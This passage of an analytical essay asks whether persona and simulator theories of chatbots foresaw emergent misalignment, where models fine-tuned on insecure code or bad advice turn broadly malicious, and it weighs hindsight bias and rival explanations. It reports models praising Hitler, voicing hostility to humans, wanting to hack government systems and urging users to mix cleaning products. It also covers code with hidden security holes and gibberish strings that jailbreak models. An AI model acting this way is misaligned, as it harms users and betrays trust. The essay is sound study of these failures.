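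This passage and the later experiment have one important idea in common, which is that the bad characters are in the model before the harmful training begins. They differ in most other respects:

| | Passage of January 2024 | Insecure-code experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning from ratings | Fine-tuning on example answers |
| What the training encourages | Tricks that win a rater's approval | Code with an unannounced security hole |
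| What becomes more common | The same tricks | Malicious answers on unrelated subjects |
| How it seems to the user | Pleasant | Openly hostile |

The third row matters most. In the passage, training strengthens the behaviour it rewards, which almost any theory of learning implies, including theories that don't involve characters. People were surprised in 2025 that training on one behaviour brought out others, and the passage does not mention this. If anything, it would lead a reader to expect a more charming assistant, because one that recommended expired drugs to bored users would get poor ratings.

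Dearnaley replies that he was mainly discussing deceit but deliberately wrote in general terms because malice was obviously another possibility. He also sees the psychopaths as an early mention of the "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers later found in GPT-4o. This is partly fair, but listing many bad habits that training might reward is different from claiming that rewarding one of them produces the rest.

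Other parts of the essay come closer to the result than the passage he quotes. In one of them, Dearnaley imagines that somebody fine-tunes a base model on the whole of 4chan, a forum known for trolling and extreme politics, and then gives it the opening of an academic paper. He expected some combination of the following:

- The model finds its old knowledge of academic writing and continues the paper normally, if less well than before.
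- The forum's habits leak into the paper, so that the author adds shocking pictures or does some "rather academic trolling".
- The model treats the paper as something quoted on the forum, where other users make fun of it.

The leak Dearnaley described is a spread of bad behaviour to unrelated material, and he described it a year before anyone reported one from insecure code. It is still quite different from emergent misalignment, because 4chan has abuse and extremism on every subject, so the training isn't narrow. Dearnaley also gave no probabilities for the three outcomes, so a normal academic paper would have been consistent with what he wrote too.

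The essay also discusses the Waluigi effect, named after the evil counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. This is the conjecture that a model playing a well-behaved character can turn into that character's opposite, because villains often pose as good people and evil twins are common in fiction. Dearnaley suggested that the assistant characters a chat model could play might fall into two groups, one honest, helpful and harmless and the other their evil twins. When the insecure-code result came out, the writer Gwern asked whether it was "hard evidence at last" for the effect.

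Dearnaley also imagines hiring Stephen King to write all of an assistant's training answers. Almost every assistant the model then produced would resemble King in some way, whatever subject it was asked about.

From these three ideas, someone could have predicted that a model trained on sabotaged code might answer questions about boredom or dinner parties the way a person who writes such code would. Dearnaley's essay contains the ideas but doesn't combine them into that prediction. The fine-tuning experiments by Joshi and colleagues arguably came closer, because a bad habit did spread to new questions, though they tested only truthfulness.

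Dearnaley concedes that nobody guided by the simulator account discovered the effect before Evans's team. He calls this quite an omission, since the account's supporters could easily have run the experiments at least a year earlier. He also warns that people can easily fool themselves about what was obvious. He reports, from conversations with Betley and another collaborator, that the team had read janus's essay but did not use it to choose their experiments, and that the results surprised them.

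He thinks this last point counts in favor of the account. He compares the team to naturalists who had read Darwin, paid him little attention, and came home with specimens that supported evolution anyway. The comparison helps answer the worry that supporters of the theory went looking for an experiment that would suit it. But it also weakens the claim that the result was obvious, because the team knew the theory, designed the training data and were about to ask the questions, yet didn't expect it.

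Barnes's account of prediction gives credit for endorsing a theory before learning of the result. Dearnaley would get some credit on this account, because he publicly endorsed the simulator account in January 2024. The amount depends on how strongly the simulator account implied the result, and his own later analysis lists several kinds of people who might write insecure code, some of whom would behave well in other situations.

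### Expecting something strange

A commenter on the forum LessWrong said he had always assumed that training would generalise in all sorts of crazy ways, and that five years earlier he would have predicted exactly this kind of thing, with emergent misalignment as one example. His other examples were a model that cares about stimulating its own reward, one that follows a moral principle humans can't understand, and one that tries very hard to predict text in some abstract sense.

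These examples are all fairly alien. Another commenter pointed out that the insecure-code models behaved more like cartoon villains, which are very familiar characters. The first commenter's general expectation was right, but his examples didn't resemble what happened. He might answer that this proves his point, since he had said that nobody could foresee the details. He also thought it was a mistake to focus on this one effect when other strange ones were sure to follow.

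An expectation of this kind deserves some credit, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much. Suppose the commenter thought it 90% likely that training on insecure code would have some strange side effect, and considered 30 kinds of side effect equally likely. He then gave broad malice a probability of 3%. Someone who considered the same 30 kinds equally likely, but thought a strange side effect only 10% likely overall, gave broad malice about 0.3%, so the result favours the commenter's view over that person's by nine to one. If a third person had given broad malice a 30% chance, the result would favour her view over the commenter's by ten to one.

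All this assumes that he held the view five years earlier, with roughly that confidence, which can be hard to tell. In another comment on the forum, from a discussion of how well AI systems generalise, the writer accepted that recent evidence counted against some views people held in 2022, after first arguing that it changed nothing. Those views had gone out of fashion and the writer had stopped thinking about them, so it was easy to feel that the surviving view was the one the writer "did have all along".

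### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, once the outcome is known. Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated it with short accounts of events that his readers were unlikely to know about. One account described fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group of students read the account without an ending and estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence saying how the fighting ended, and each group was given a different outcome.

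Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% and 38%. Students who read an ending rated it as more probable whichever ending it was, so the history of the actual war can't explain the difference. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, but they still rated the ending they had read as more probable than the other students did.

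Replications have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated that further experiment with 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) and found the bias again. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that success alongside two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One of the failures, a preregistered 2025 study, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The original numbers are therefore best read as an illustration, and the size of the bias probably depends on the material and the wording of the question.

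Paul Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiment used scientific results, which makes it closer to the case of emergent misalignment. They described studies with two possible outcomes. In one study, researchers inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, and watch whether the virgin rat starts to behave like a mother. Some participants read that the researchers were about to do this, and were asked to suppose each outcome in turn. Others read how the first rat had behaved. Everyone then judged how likely further rats were to do the same. Those who thought the result was already known were more confident that it would be repeated, although both groups were reasoning from the same supposed first result.

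This finding has held up better. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, a successful one with 608 people, again by Chen's team. The groups' averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations. If the judgements follow a bell curve, about 66% of the people who know the outcome are more confident than the average person who doesn't. The effect is real but moderate, and it would not make a result that seemed absurd seem certain.

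According to *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, hindsight can make people misremember their earlier judgement, feel that the outcome was bound to happen, or feel that they knew it would happen, and each of these effects can occur without the others. Fischhoff and Beyth studied memory by asking people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asking them to recall their predictions. People tended to remember their predictions as closer to the actual outcome than they had been.

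Someone who says "I expected that" about emergent misalignment may be making any of these mistakes. Only a misremembered prediction can be checked against a document. When Mowshowitz looked up Fraser's actual prediction, he found it was true but much vaguer.

Sometimes an outcome should seem more likely after it has happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. The first four draws produce two of each colour, so the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, and every mixture was equally likely at the start, the probability of drawing another blue ball rises to 57%. It then makes sense to think that blue was a slightly better bet than it had seemed, but it would be a mistake to claim to have said 57% all along. Similarly, anyone who has read the insecure-code paper should now think it fairly likely that training on bad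 advice will produce broad malice, but they may not have thought so in January 2025, before the paper came out.

Hindsight can distort how people weigh a theory in two ways. A supporter may exaggerate how likely the theory made the result, which makes the result look like stronger evidence for the theory than it is. A sceptic may exaggerate how likely the result was without the theory, which makes it look like weaker evidence than it is. Dearnaley risks the first error when he calls the result obvious on the simulator account. The referee who found it unsurprising because of earlier work on refusal risks the second. The errors may partly cancel across the field, but someone who makes only one of them will still misjudge the evidence.

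### Explaining the result that didn't happen

People can reduce hindsight bias by asking themselves how they would have explained the opposite outcome. Slovic and Fischhoff found that this made participants less confident that a reported result had been likely, though it did not eliminate the effect. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar technique on people with strong views about the death penalty, who were reading studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair made little difference, but they became less biased when they asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

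Simply asking people to set the outcome aside may also reduce hindsight bias more than the early work suggested. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first gave it a probability of about 59%. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't know it, they lowered their estimate to 49%, about the drop expected if they had corrected for the whole bias. It is less certain that a researcher could do the same for a result she has discussed for a year.

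The opposite of emergent misalignment would have been easy to explain. If the fine-tuned GPT-4o had written insecure code but stayed friendly about everything else, few people would have been puzzled. Neural networks can learn narrow habits, as Evans says in his interview, and the 6,000 code examples contain nothing about dictators or bored users. A supporter of the persona accounts could have added that the model had taken on the persona of a careless programmer rather than a saboteur. Teortaxes expected something of this sort.

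This exercise has real examples, because GPT-4o mini and most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed little or no consistent effect after training on insecure code. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what makes the code deceptive, and says that part of the variation remains unexplained. His suggestion is plausible, but it also came after the results. Even someone who thinks broad malice was obvious might not have predicted which models wouldn't show it.

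### Writing forecasts down in advance

A more reliable protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the result. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope did this on a large scale in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). About 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately as often as they could for ten minutes, under 18 schemes of payment and encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts how the workers had done under three of the schemes and asked them to forecast the other 15. The average of the forecasts was more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts.

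With Eva Vivalt, they later argued that researchers should collect such forecasts routinely. Readers of a finished study can easily believe that they already knew the answer, and earlier forecasts show whether they did. If experts expected a large effect and the experiment found none, the forecasts also show that the result is informative, when it might otherwise seem like a failure.

This works well only if the forecasts are numerical. If one researcher gives a result a probability of 5% and another gives it 40%, the result favours the second researcher's view by eight to one. "Surprising" and "not that surprising" can't be compared this way, because people use the words differently.

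Researchers have begun to test how well people can predict the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed experts in language processing pairs of competing research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance, while a language model the team trained for the task reached 64.4% on the same pairs. The experts were choosing between two closely matched methods, whereas the insecure-code experiment tested whether an effect would occur at all. Still, if experts are often wrong about ordinary results, their failure to foresee an extraordinary one tells us little about whether a good theory would have implied it.

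Soon after the emergent misalignment paper came out, Mowshowitz discussed possible follow-up experiments with Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model released that same week. Claude gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model. Evans and his co-authors later reported in conference slides that it does. When the conversation format presented the model as an assistant, 58% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 3% after training on secure code. When the format called it "User_2", the figures were 6% and 2%.

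A single success like this is weak evidence that the forecaster understands the subject. The outcome favours a forecaster who said 85% over someone who says 50% to everything by only 1.7 to one. But we know what the forecast was, and that it didn't become bolder afterwards.

### How good was the survey?

The survey by Evans's team had some of the same strengths. The respondents answered before they could know the result, so hindsight could not affect them. The researchers also sensibly hid the real results in a long list, because respondents could have guessed the answer if asked only whether training on insecure code might make a model praise Hitler. Respondents only had to recognise the result as likely, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted. If they still found it highly surprising, very few of them would probably have predicted it on their own.

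In other respects the survey falls well short of DellaVigna and Pope's standard. Evans said the respondents were researchers, and in his thread he presented the question as one about AI safety researchers, but he did not say there how many there were or how the team chose them. Answers from twenty colleagues in the same office would be much weaker evidence than answers from 200 people across the field. It is also unclear what else was on the list. If most of the other items were ordinary, a result involving Hitler would stand out, and if most were equally strange, respondents might have rated everything as surprising.

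Respondents also seem to have rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, and an improbable result isn't always surprising. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, ticket 417 has one chance in a thousand, but nobody is surprised when it wins. People are usually surprised when an improbable result also conflicts with how they think the world works. The ratings therefore suggest that broad malice conflicted with what respondents believed about language models, but they don't show whether respondents would have given it a 1% or a 15% chance.

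Whether the result was predictable also depends on how specifically it is described. Evans reported that the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans were especially surprising. A specific outcome can never be more probable than a general one that includes it, so a researcher might have thought it quite likely that the model would misbehave outside programming but very unlikely that it would invite Nazi leaders to dinner. The persona accounts also explain the general misbehavior better than they explain the choice of dinner guests.

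The survey's greatest limitation for judging these accounts is that it did not compare people who accepted them with people who did not, or at least Evans never reported doing so. Suppose 30 researchers who thought of chatbots as simulated characters had given broad malice an average probability of 30%, and 30 who rejected that idea had given it 5%. That would have been good evidence that the idea gave people reason to expect the result before anyone knew it. If both groups had said 5%, the persona accounts would have looked much more like after-the-fact explanations. Nobody can run that survey on the insecure-code experiment now, because almost anyone qualified to answer has heard how it turned out.

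## What results would persona accounts rule out?

Karl Popper complained in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that some theories can explain anything people do. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression, while the second had redirected his impulses to a good purpose. A follower of Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Supporters counted such cases as confirmations, but Popper thought they showed the weakness of both theories, since nothing either man did could have counted against them.

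His complaint suggests a test that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what they expected. We can describe the opposite of the actual result and ask whether the theory's supporters could have explained that too. An ingenious person can explain almost anything, so we also have to compare what the two explanations assume. If explaining the opposite result requires a far-fetched assumption and explaining the actual one doesn't, the theory did favour the actual result. If the assumptions are about equally believable, the result gives the theory little support.

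### A model that stays friendly

A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues applied this test to insecure code. The commenter thought that if emergent misalignment had never occurred, supporters of the persona selection model would have said that the language model had correctly inferred a careless but well-meaning programmer. The commenter also argued that the actual result should count against the theory, because careless programmers vastly outnumber competent saboteurs, so a language model that reasons about who wrote the code should stay harmless about 99% of the time.

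One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. The commenter disagreed, pointing out that some developers give everyone full permissions on their files just to make an error message go away. The author responded by estimating that about a sixth of the examples insert a command, which nobody asked for, that lets every user of a machine read, alter and run a file. The author also cited an example in which the model completes a health app by passing users' data to a Python function whose documentation warns, in a large red box, against using it on untrusted data. The disagreement is partly factual, and checking how often such code appears in well-meaning people's projects could help resolve it.

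The author also said that an absence of emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the persona selection model, though it would have been absurd to count it in the model's favour. This is consistent with treating emergent misalignment as strong evidence for the model. Suppose broad malice has a probability of 10% under the persona selection model and 1% under the alternatives. Broad malice then favours the model by ten to one, while its absence favours the alternatives by only 1.1 to one. However, someone who defends the model this way has to accept that the result was unlikely under the model too, and can't also say that it was to be expected.

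The author replied to the commenter's point about numbers that we should compare the fine-tuned model with the original one. If saboteurs are more likely than other people to write the code, they must become more probable, however rare they are. This is correct, so given that assumption, the account rules out a fall in the probability of a malicious character. It doesn't rule out a rise too small to notice. If a malicious character starts with a probability of one in a thousand, becomes five times as probable and gives openly malicious answers 40% of the time, only 0.2% of the model's answers will be malicious. A researcher who collected 800 answers would have about a 20% chance of seeing none.

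The author added that emergent misalignment had moved them towards the persona view, so they had not started with the view and looked for evidence to fit it. This reasonably answers a charge of cherry-picking. But it also means that, on Barnes's account, the result can't count as a successful prediction for this author, because their endorsement partly depended on it.

### Who would write such code?

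Dearnaley, who thinks the simulator account made emergent misalignment obvious, also rejects carelessness as the explanation. The code examples always contain a security hole and never any other kind of mistake, whereas bad programmers would make other mistakes too. He listed the people who might write such code, then described their behaviour to Claude without naming the experiment and asked for its suggestions. The table combines the two lists and sorts the characters by how they would probably behave on other subjects.

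| Who might write the code | Likely behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| A troll who vandalises code for fun | Offensive on any subject |
| Someone who despises or resents the user | Hostile or undermining |
| A compulsive saboteur | Undermining |
| A spy or criminal hacker posing as an assistant | Helpful, to avoid suspicion |
| A programmer who wants to be needed for repairs | Helpful |
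| An assistant preparing examples for a security teacher | Helpful, perhaps keen on computer security |
| An AI safety researcher trying to break models | Hard to predict |

Dearnaley included the safety researcher as a joke, but the other entries are serious, and several describe people who would answer questions about boredom or dinner parties politely. If the fine-tuned GPT-4o had done so, a supporter could have said that it was playing a spy or a teacher's assistant. That explanation doesn't depend on the careless programmer, so showing that the code looks deliberate would not have ruled out a friendly model.

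Dearnaley gave the troll no more than about 20%, and found most of the alternatives implausible too. He also thinks further examples would never distinguish between them, because everyone on the list would write the same code. The amount of malice then depends on how common trolls are in the model's starting distribution, compared with spies and teaching assistants. His 20% is a guess about this, and he made it after the misalignment rates were public.

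Dearnaley also assumes that fine-tuning leaves some of the old assistant in place and does some general damage. In one malicious answer, the model left out a space in a numbered list, which he thought might be a sign of this damage. With these assumptions, a supporter can attribute a hostile answer to the troll, a polite one to the spy or the old assistant, and a garbled one to the damage. Hardly any individual answer could then contradict the account, so a test would have to use the proportions of each kind of answer, which he doesn't derive.

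Researchers could remove much of this freedom before training anything. They could show a base model the insecure code, have it continue with a description of the programmer, and count how many descriptions fit each character. If nearly all of them fit a friendly teaching assistant and the training still produced a troll, supporters of persona accounts would find the result hard to explain.

### Miscounted letters, bad arithmetic and gibberish

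Under the heading "complicating evidence", Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that no human character would show, and argue that their model can accommodate them. They imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Either way, the author is trying to write the character, whereas an author who used the number as part of a coded message to readers would have a different aim. They think a chatbot's strange mistakes are mostly like the ones an author makes out of ignorance, so the persona selection model implies human-like intentions but not human-like competence.

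Scientists often protect a theory by adding an assumption, and sometimes they are right to. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Some proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Astronomers later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. In both cases, they could check the assumption independently of the orbit it was meant to explain, by looking for the planet.

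When a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the explanation may be limited ability. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which is an independent reason to expect trouble with spelling. A model that lacks the ability should make the mistake whichever character it plays. If it counted correctly as a proofreader in a story but wrongly as the Assistant, limited ability would be the wrong explanation.

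When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, but answered that it was incorrect. It then reversed itself and apologised for the confusion. A lack of ability can't explain the wrong answer, because the model had already worked out the right one. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model predicts that the Assistant will say "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but also predicts that the Assistant will be knowledgeable, and that it combines the two predictions badly.

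Part of this explanation is testable. If the model has a habit of saying "no", it should contradict itself much less often when the sum in the question is wrong, and the contradictions should stop if developers train the habit away. But the habit is enough to explain the mistake without the actor, which adds no testable predictions. A supporter could also explain any other inconsistency by supposing another pair of contradictory directions.

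The hardest case for persona accounts is meaningless text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests. Andy Zou and colleagues found such strings in 2023 using an automated search. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model predicts the Assistant will be more obliging towards people who type nonsense, so they don't attribute the effect to a change of character. They think the strings exploit bugs in the model that impair its portrayal of the Assistant.

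The search was for strings that make the answer begin with agreement. The persona selection model explains why the rest of the answer follows, since a character who has started to help will probably continue. It doesn't explain the opening words, and neither does calling their cause a bug. A commenter suggested that the gibberish might change the character by conveying to the model that the Assistant should give in to a desire to please. So the character stayed the same under one persona-friendly explanation and changed under another.

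A measurement could help decide between them. Lu and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found a direction in models' internal activity that seems to track how much a model is being the Assistant. Researchers could check whether the gibberish shifts the activity along that direction. If it doesn't, the case for a bug is stronger, but supporters would also have to accept that something other than the character determined the behaviour in this case.

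*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes that the persona selection model is roughly true, but remarks that Anthropic's researchers listed it alongside half a dozen other hypotheses in what felt like free association. The list does give a supporter many ways to explain a result. When Claude favoured the coin flip that led to the harmless task, the possible explanations included that the model has preferences of its own, that the story tends to go as the Assistant would like, and that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues admit that their observations do little to decide between these views.

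### Crude but harmless answers

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), J Bostock fine-tuned a model on something much less sinister than sabotage. Claude wrote the training data, which consisted of 200 correct and harmless answers that all had something to do with excrement. For example, the assistant says "dog poo" when asked what might be on a pavement, and it advises a farmer to spread manure. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the answers.

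Bostock trained GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, on them and asked it the eight original questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare but much more common than from the original model. In some, the model said it wanted to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

Evans pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself make 1% or 2% of answers misaligned on these questions. Bostock then added a control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same questions, which gave fewer harmful answers. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because the crude answers were further from what the model would normally have written, so training on them had to change the model more.

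The persona explanation came in the comments. One commenter thought that people who say "dog poo" when asked about pavements are more likely to behave badly elsewhere. A parent wrote that their daughters, all under six, become deliberately disobedient once they start talking about poop, and half-jokingly offered this as more evidence that AIs are human-like.

If the model had stayed harmless, the result would have been at least as easy to explain. Farmers spread manure and doctors order stool samples, and both appear in the examples Bostock gave Claude to imitate. Most people who mention excrement when answering a question about crops or diagnosis are trying to help.

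Two commenters proposed contradictory causes. One suggested that the pre-training text contains few signs of a chatbot's safe behaviour, so the behaviour is fragile and wears off with more training. The other thought the text contains so much about chatbots that the model has learned they don't normally talk this way. The evidence therefore doesn't fit a normal chatbot, and the smallest change that would fit it is to play an evil version of ChatGPT. Only the second is a persona explanation. The commenter who gave it admitted that it was arguably concerning that the two had proposed opposite causes and each found their own plausible, though there might really be two mechanisms.

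In *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another experimenter rewrote the crude answers in the voice of a spiritual teacher who believes that everything, including excrement, is one awareness. The model trained on these answers became less misaligned than Bostock's, although its training text was even further from its normal writing. That distance alone therefore can't explain Bostock's result. A supporter of the persona accounts could explain the difference by saying that mystics tend to be gentle, but if the model had turned malicious, the supporter could have pointed to gurus who exploit their followers.

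Persona accounts would be easier to refute if they specified what kind of misbehaviour to expect. The title of another experimenter's post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, suggests that the kind varies with the training. If the character explains the behaviour, a model trained to swear should misbehave like a foul-mouthed person, and one trained on sabotaged code should misbehave like a saboteur. A supporter could write descriptions of both in advance and ask judges to match them to unlabelled answers from the two models. If the judges did no better than chance, the explanation would have failed.

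### Should small models show the effect?

Betley and colleagues make a claim in their supplement that seems to rule out more results. They think the best current explanation is that a model infers the malicious intention behind the training data and carries it over to other situations. They call this relatively advanced reasoning that "would be extremely surprising in weak models". In support, they report very little misalignment in GPT-3.5 and more in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1 mini. They also cite two studies that found more misalignment in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion.

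But the replication that used bad advice found the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, one sixty-fourth the size of the larger Qwen model. Betley and colleagues cite that replication because the effect grew with model size there too, as the trend predicts. Still, finding the effect in such a small model makes their explanation harder to accept. Either a model that small can infer malicious intent, in which case the reasoning is less advanced than they thought, or something simpler can produce the effect.

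A supporter could reply that models recognise dangerous medical advice more easily than security holes in code. This is a good reply because researchers could test it separately, by checking before any fine-tuning whether each model can distinguish good advice from bad and secure code from insecure. If models that failed this check still became broadly malicious after fine-tuning, the explanation would be wrong for them.

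Supporters could also reply that the small models' misalignment isn't really broad. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post about the replication, argued that its models misbehaved across different topics, but only when asked for open-ended advice. The response was that this depends on the definition of "broad". That may be so, but supporters would have to choose the definition before seeing the results. Otherwise they could accept small models that fit the explanation and dismiss the others as too narrow.

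### What the accounts do exclude

Popper's complaint is too strong if applied to the persona accounts as a whole. With modest assumptions, they rule out at least the results in this table, though supporters would have some way to resist each one.

| Result that would count against the accounts | Why | How a supporter might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code has the same effect whether or not the user requests it | Only unrequested code suggests a malicious author | The model overlooked the request |
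| Training on archaic bird names changes nothing except the names of birds | Most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century | Some modern hobbyists like old names |
| Sabotaged code makes a model kinder on other subjects | Malicious characters should become more probable | A saboteur may pretend to be kind |
| The Assistant has no internal features in common with human or fictional characters | The Assistant is supposed to come from the characters learned in pre-training | Current tools miss the shared features |
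| The Assistant behaves unlike anything in the training text | No persona would act that way | The model portrayed the persona badly |

The comparison between requested and unrequested insecure code could seriously undermine persona accounts. One team has already failed to reproduce the difference, though its measurements were too imprecise to settle the question. If a large study found equal effects, supporters would also lose their explanation of inoculation prompting, which relies on the same reasoning. They would struggle to argue that the models had overlooked the requests, because researchers can easily check whether a model responds to a request for insecure code.

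The commenter who thought supporters could have explained a friendly insecure-code model had more trouble explaining the opposite result in the bird experiment, a model that used archaic bird names but otherwise stayed in the present. A supporter would have to claim that many modern people use those names for fun. The commenter suggested an obscure internet subculture but conceded that this was a stretch. The bird experiment is therefore better evidence for the persona accounts than the insecure-code experiment, at least by the opposite-result test.

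The claim about internal features could also have turned out to be false. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject or situation. Marks and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the chatbot faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. A "panic" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds both to a threat to shut the model down and to descriptions of panicking people. The Assistant's features could instead have had nothing to do with such characters.

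Some features appear only after post-training, though one study put them at less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. If so, their model would look better supported than it is.

Behaviour unlike anything in the training text is harder to use as a test because the word "persona" is so broad. It includes people, fictional characters and simple chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa. One commenter added the Tooth Fairy and automated weather stations, whose text also ends up online. Persona accounts exclude fewer kinds of behaviour as more things count as personas.

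### Is the simulator idea empty?

Critics raised a similar problem with janus's original essay. The post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* described the simulator idea as uncontested after nearly two years, and a commenter named two people who had contested it. Oliver Habryka thought the core thesis was wrong, and Alex Turner didn't think it was useful to describe language models as simulating things. Turner objected that the idea gives circular answers, such as that GPT-4 said something because it was simulating someone who would say it.

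Janus partly agreed, and later wrote that the essay mostly said obvious and uncontroversial things, and that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. Its value lay in pointing these things out to people who hadn't noticed them and giving words to people who struggled to express them.

This is a reasonable defence of the essay, since a good vocabulary can help researchers think of experiments. But emergent misalignment is not evidence for a vocabulary. If the simulator account is only the claim that generating text with a model amounts to running a simulation, it is compatible with a malicious, friendly or sloppy GPT-4o. The persona selection model makes a stronger claim, so evidence can count for or against it.

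Turner did think that one finding counted against the simulator idea. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, and he argued that an intelligent being inside the model, deciding what to simulate, would have remembered the reverse. Janus's essay doesn't claim that such a being exists. Another commenter replied that people have the same trouble, since it is easier to recall what a foreign word means than to recall the word from its meaning, so a model that simulates people should make the same mistake. Yet if models had learned the reverse easily, supporters of the simulator account would probably not have treated that as evidence against it.

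## Do rival explanations fit the same results?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that broad malice after training on insecure code has a probability of 30% under a persona account, 30% under a rival explanation, and 3% under the view that narrow training has only narrow effects. Observing broad malice then favours both the persona account and its rival over the third view by ten to one, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two. The Bayes factor is the probability of the result under one theory divided by its probability under another. For the persona account and its rival, it is 30% divided by 30%, or 1, so someone who thought the persona account twice as probable as the rival before the experiment should still think so afterwards, however surprising the result was.

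Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen other explanations of emergent misalignment. Some don't involve characters at all, while others are also based on models simulating characters but differ on what the training does to them. Like the persona selection model, they all came after the result, so timing is no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

### The efficiency account

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave well. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that models become broadly misaligned instead because training reaches that outcome more easily.

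That might be true because every question in the training data is medical, so a model that gives harmful answers to everything does exactly as well in training as one that gives them only to medical questions. The narrow model also has to represent an extra condition, which makes it more complex without improving its performance in training.

To compare the two outcomes, the researchers first had to produce a narrowly misaligned model. They tried mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on many other subjects, but this didn't work. They then added a penalty, so that training minimised, in outline:

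error on the bad medical advice + λ × change in the model's answers on other subjects

They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how heavily the change counts. The resulting model was misaligned about medicine but not in general, so a narrow solution exists, although ordinary training doesn't reach it.

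The broad solution did better on all three measures. It reduced the training error more for a given size of parameter change. Slightly disturbing each solution raised the error less in the broad one. The broad solution also had a larger effect on the model's next-word probabilities for pre-training text, which suggests it draws on something the model already used a great deal.

Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can be used to forecast how a model will generalise. If someone used the measures to compare the broad and narrow solutions for a new dataset, and then correctly forecast how far the misalignment would spread, that would be a successful prediction. So far the account only accommodates a known result, as the persona accounts do.

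In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution in another way. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. They hoped to find a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but did less damage elsewhere. They found no clear case, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested on more questions. This fits the efficiency account, but it is a weak test because, as they acknowledge, all the runs may have reached the same solution.

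Mixing in good advice may also have failed because of which advice was added. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), David Kaczér and colleagues reduced misalignment by adding harmless data chosen for that purpose.

There may also be more than one broad solution. Soligo's team found that models trained on different bad data had changed along nearly the same direction of internal activity, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. Li and colleagues found a similar result for medical and financial advice (0.77), but in the same model the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%. If training always found the same broad solution, the two directions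 should have been interchangeable.

### Is the efficiency account a rival at all?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans restated the efficiency argument in terms of the assistant's personality. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise ethical would be a very strange character, and he doesn't think the pre-training text contains one. A generally bad assistant is more probable from the start, so training reaches it more easily. On this view, the persona explains why the broad solution is efficient.

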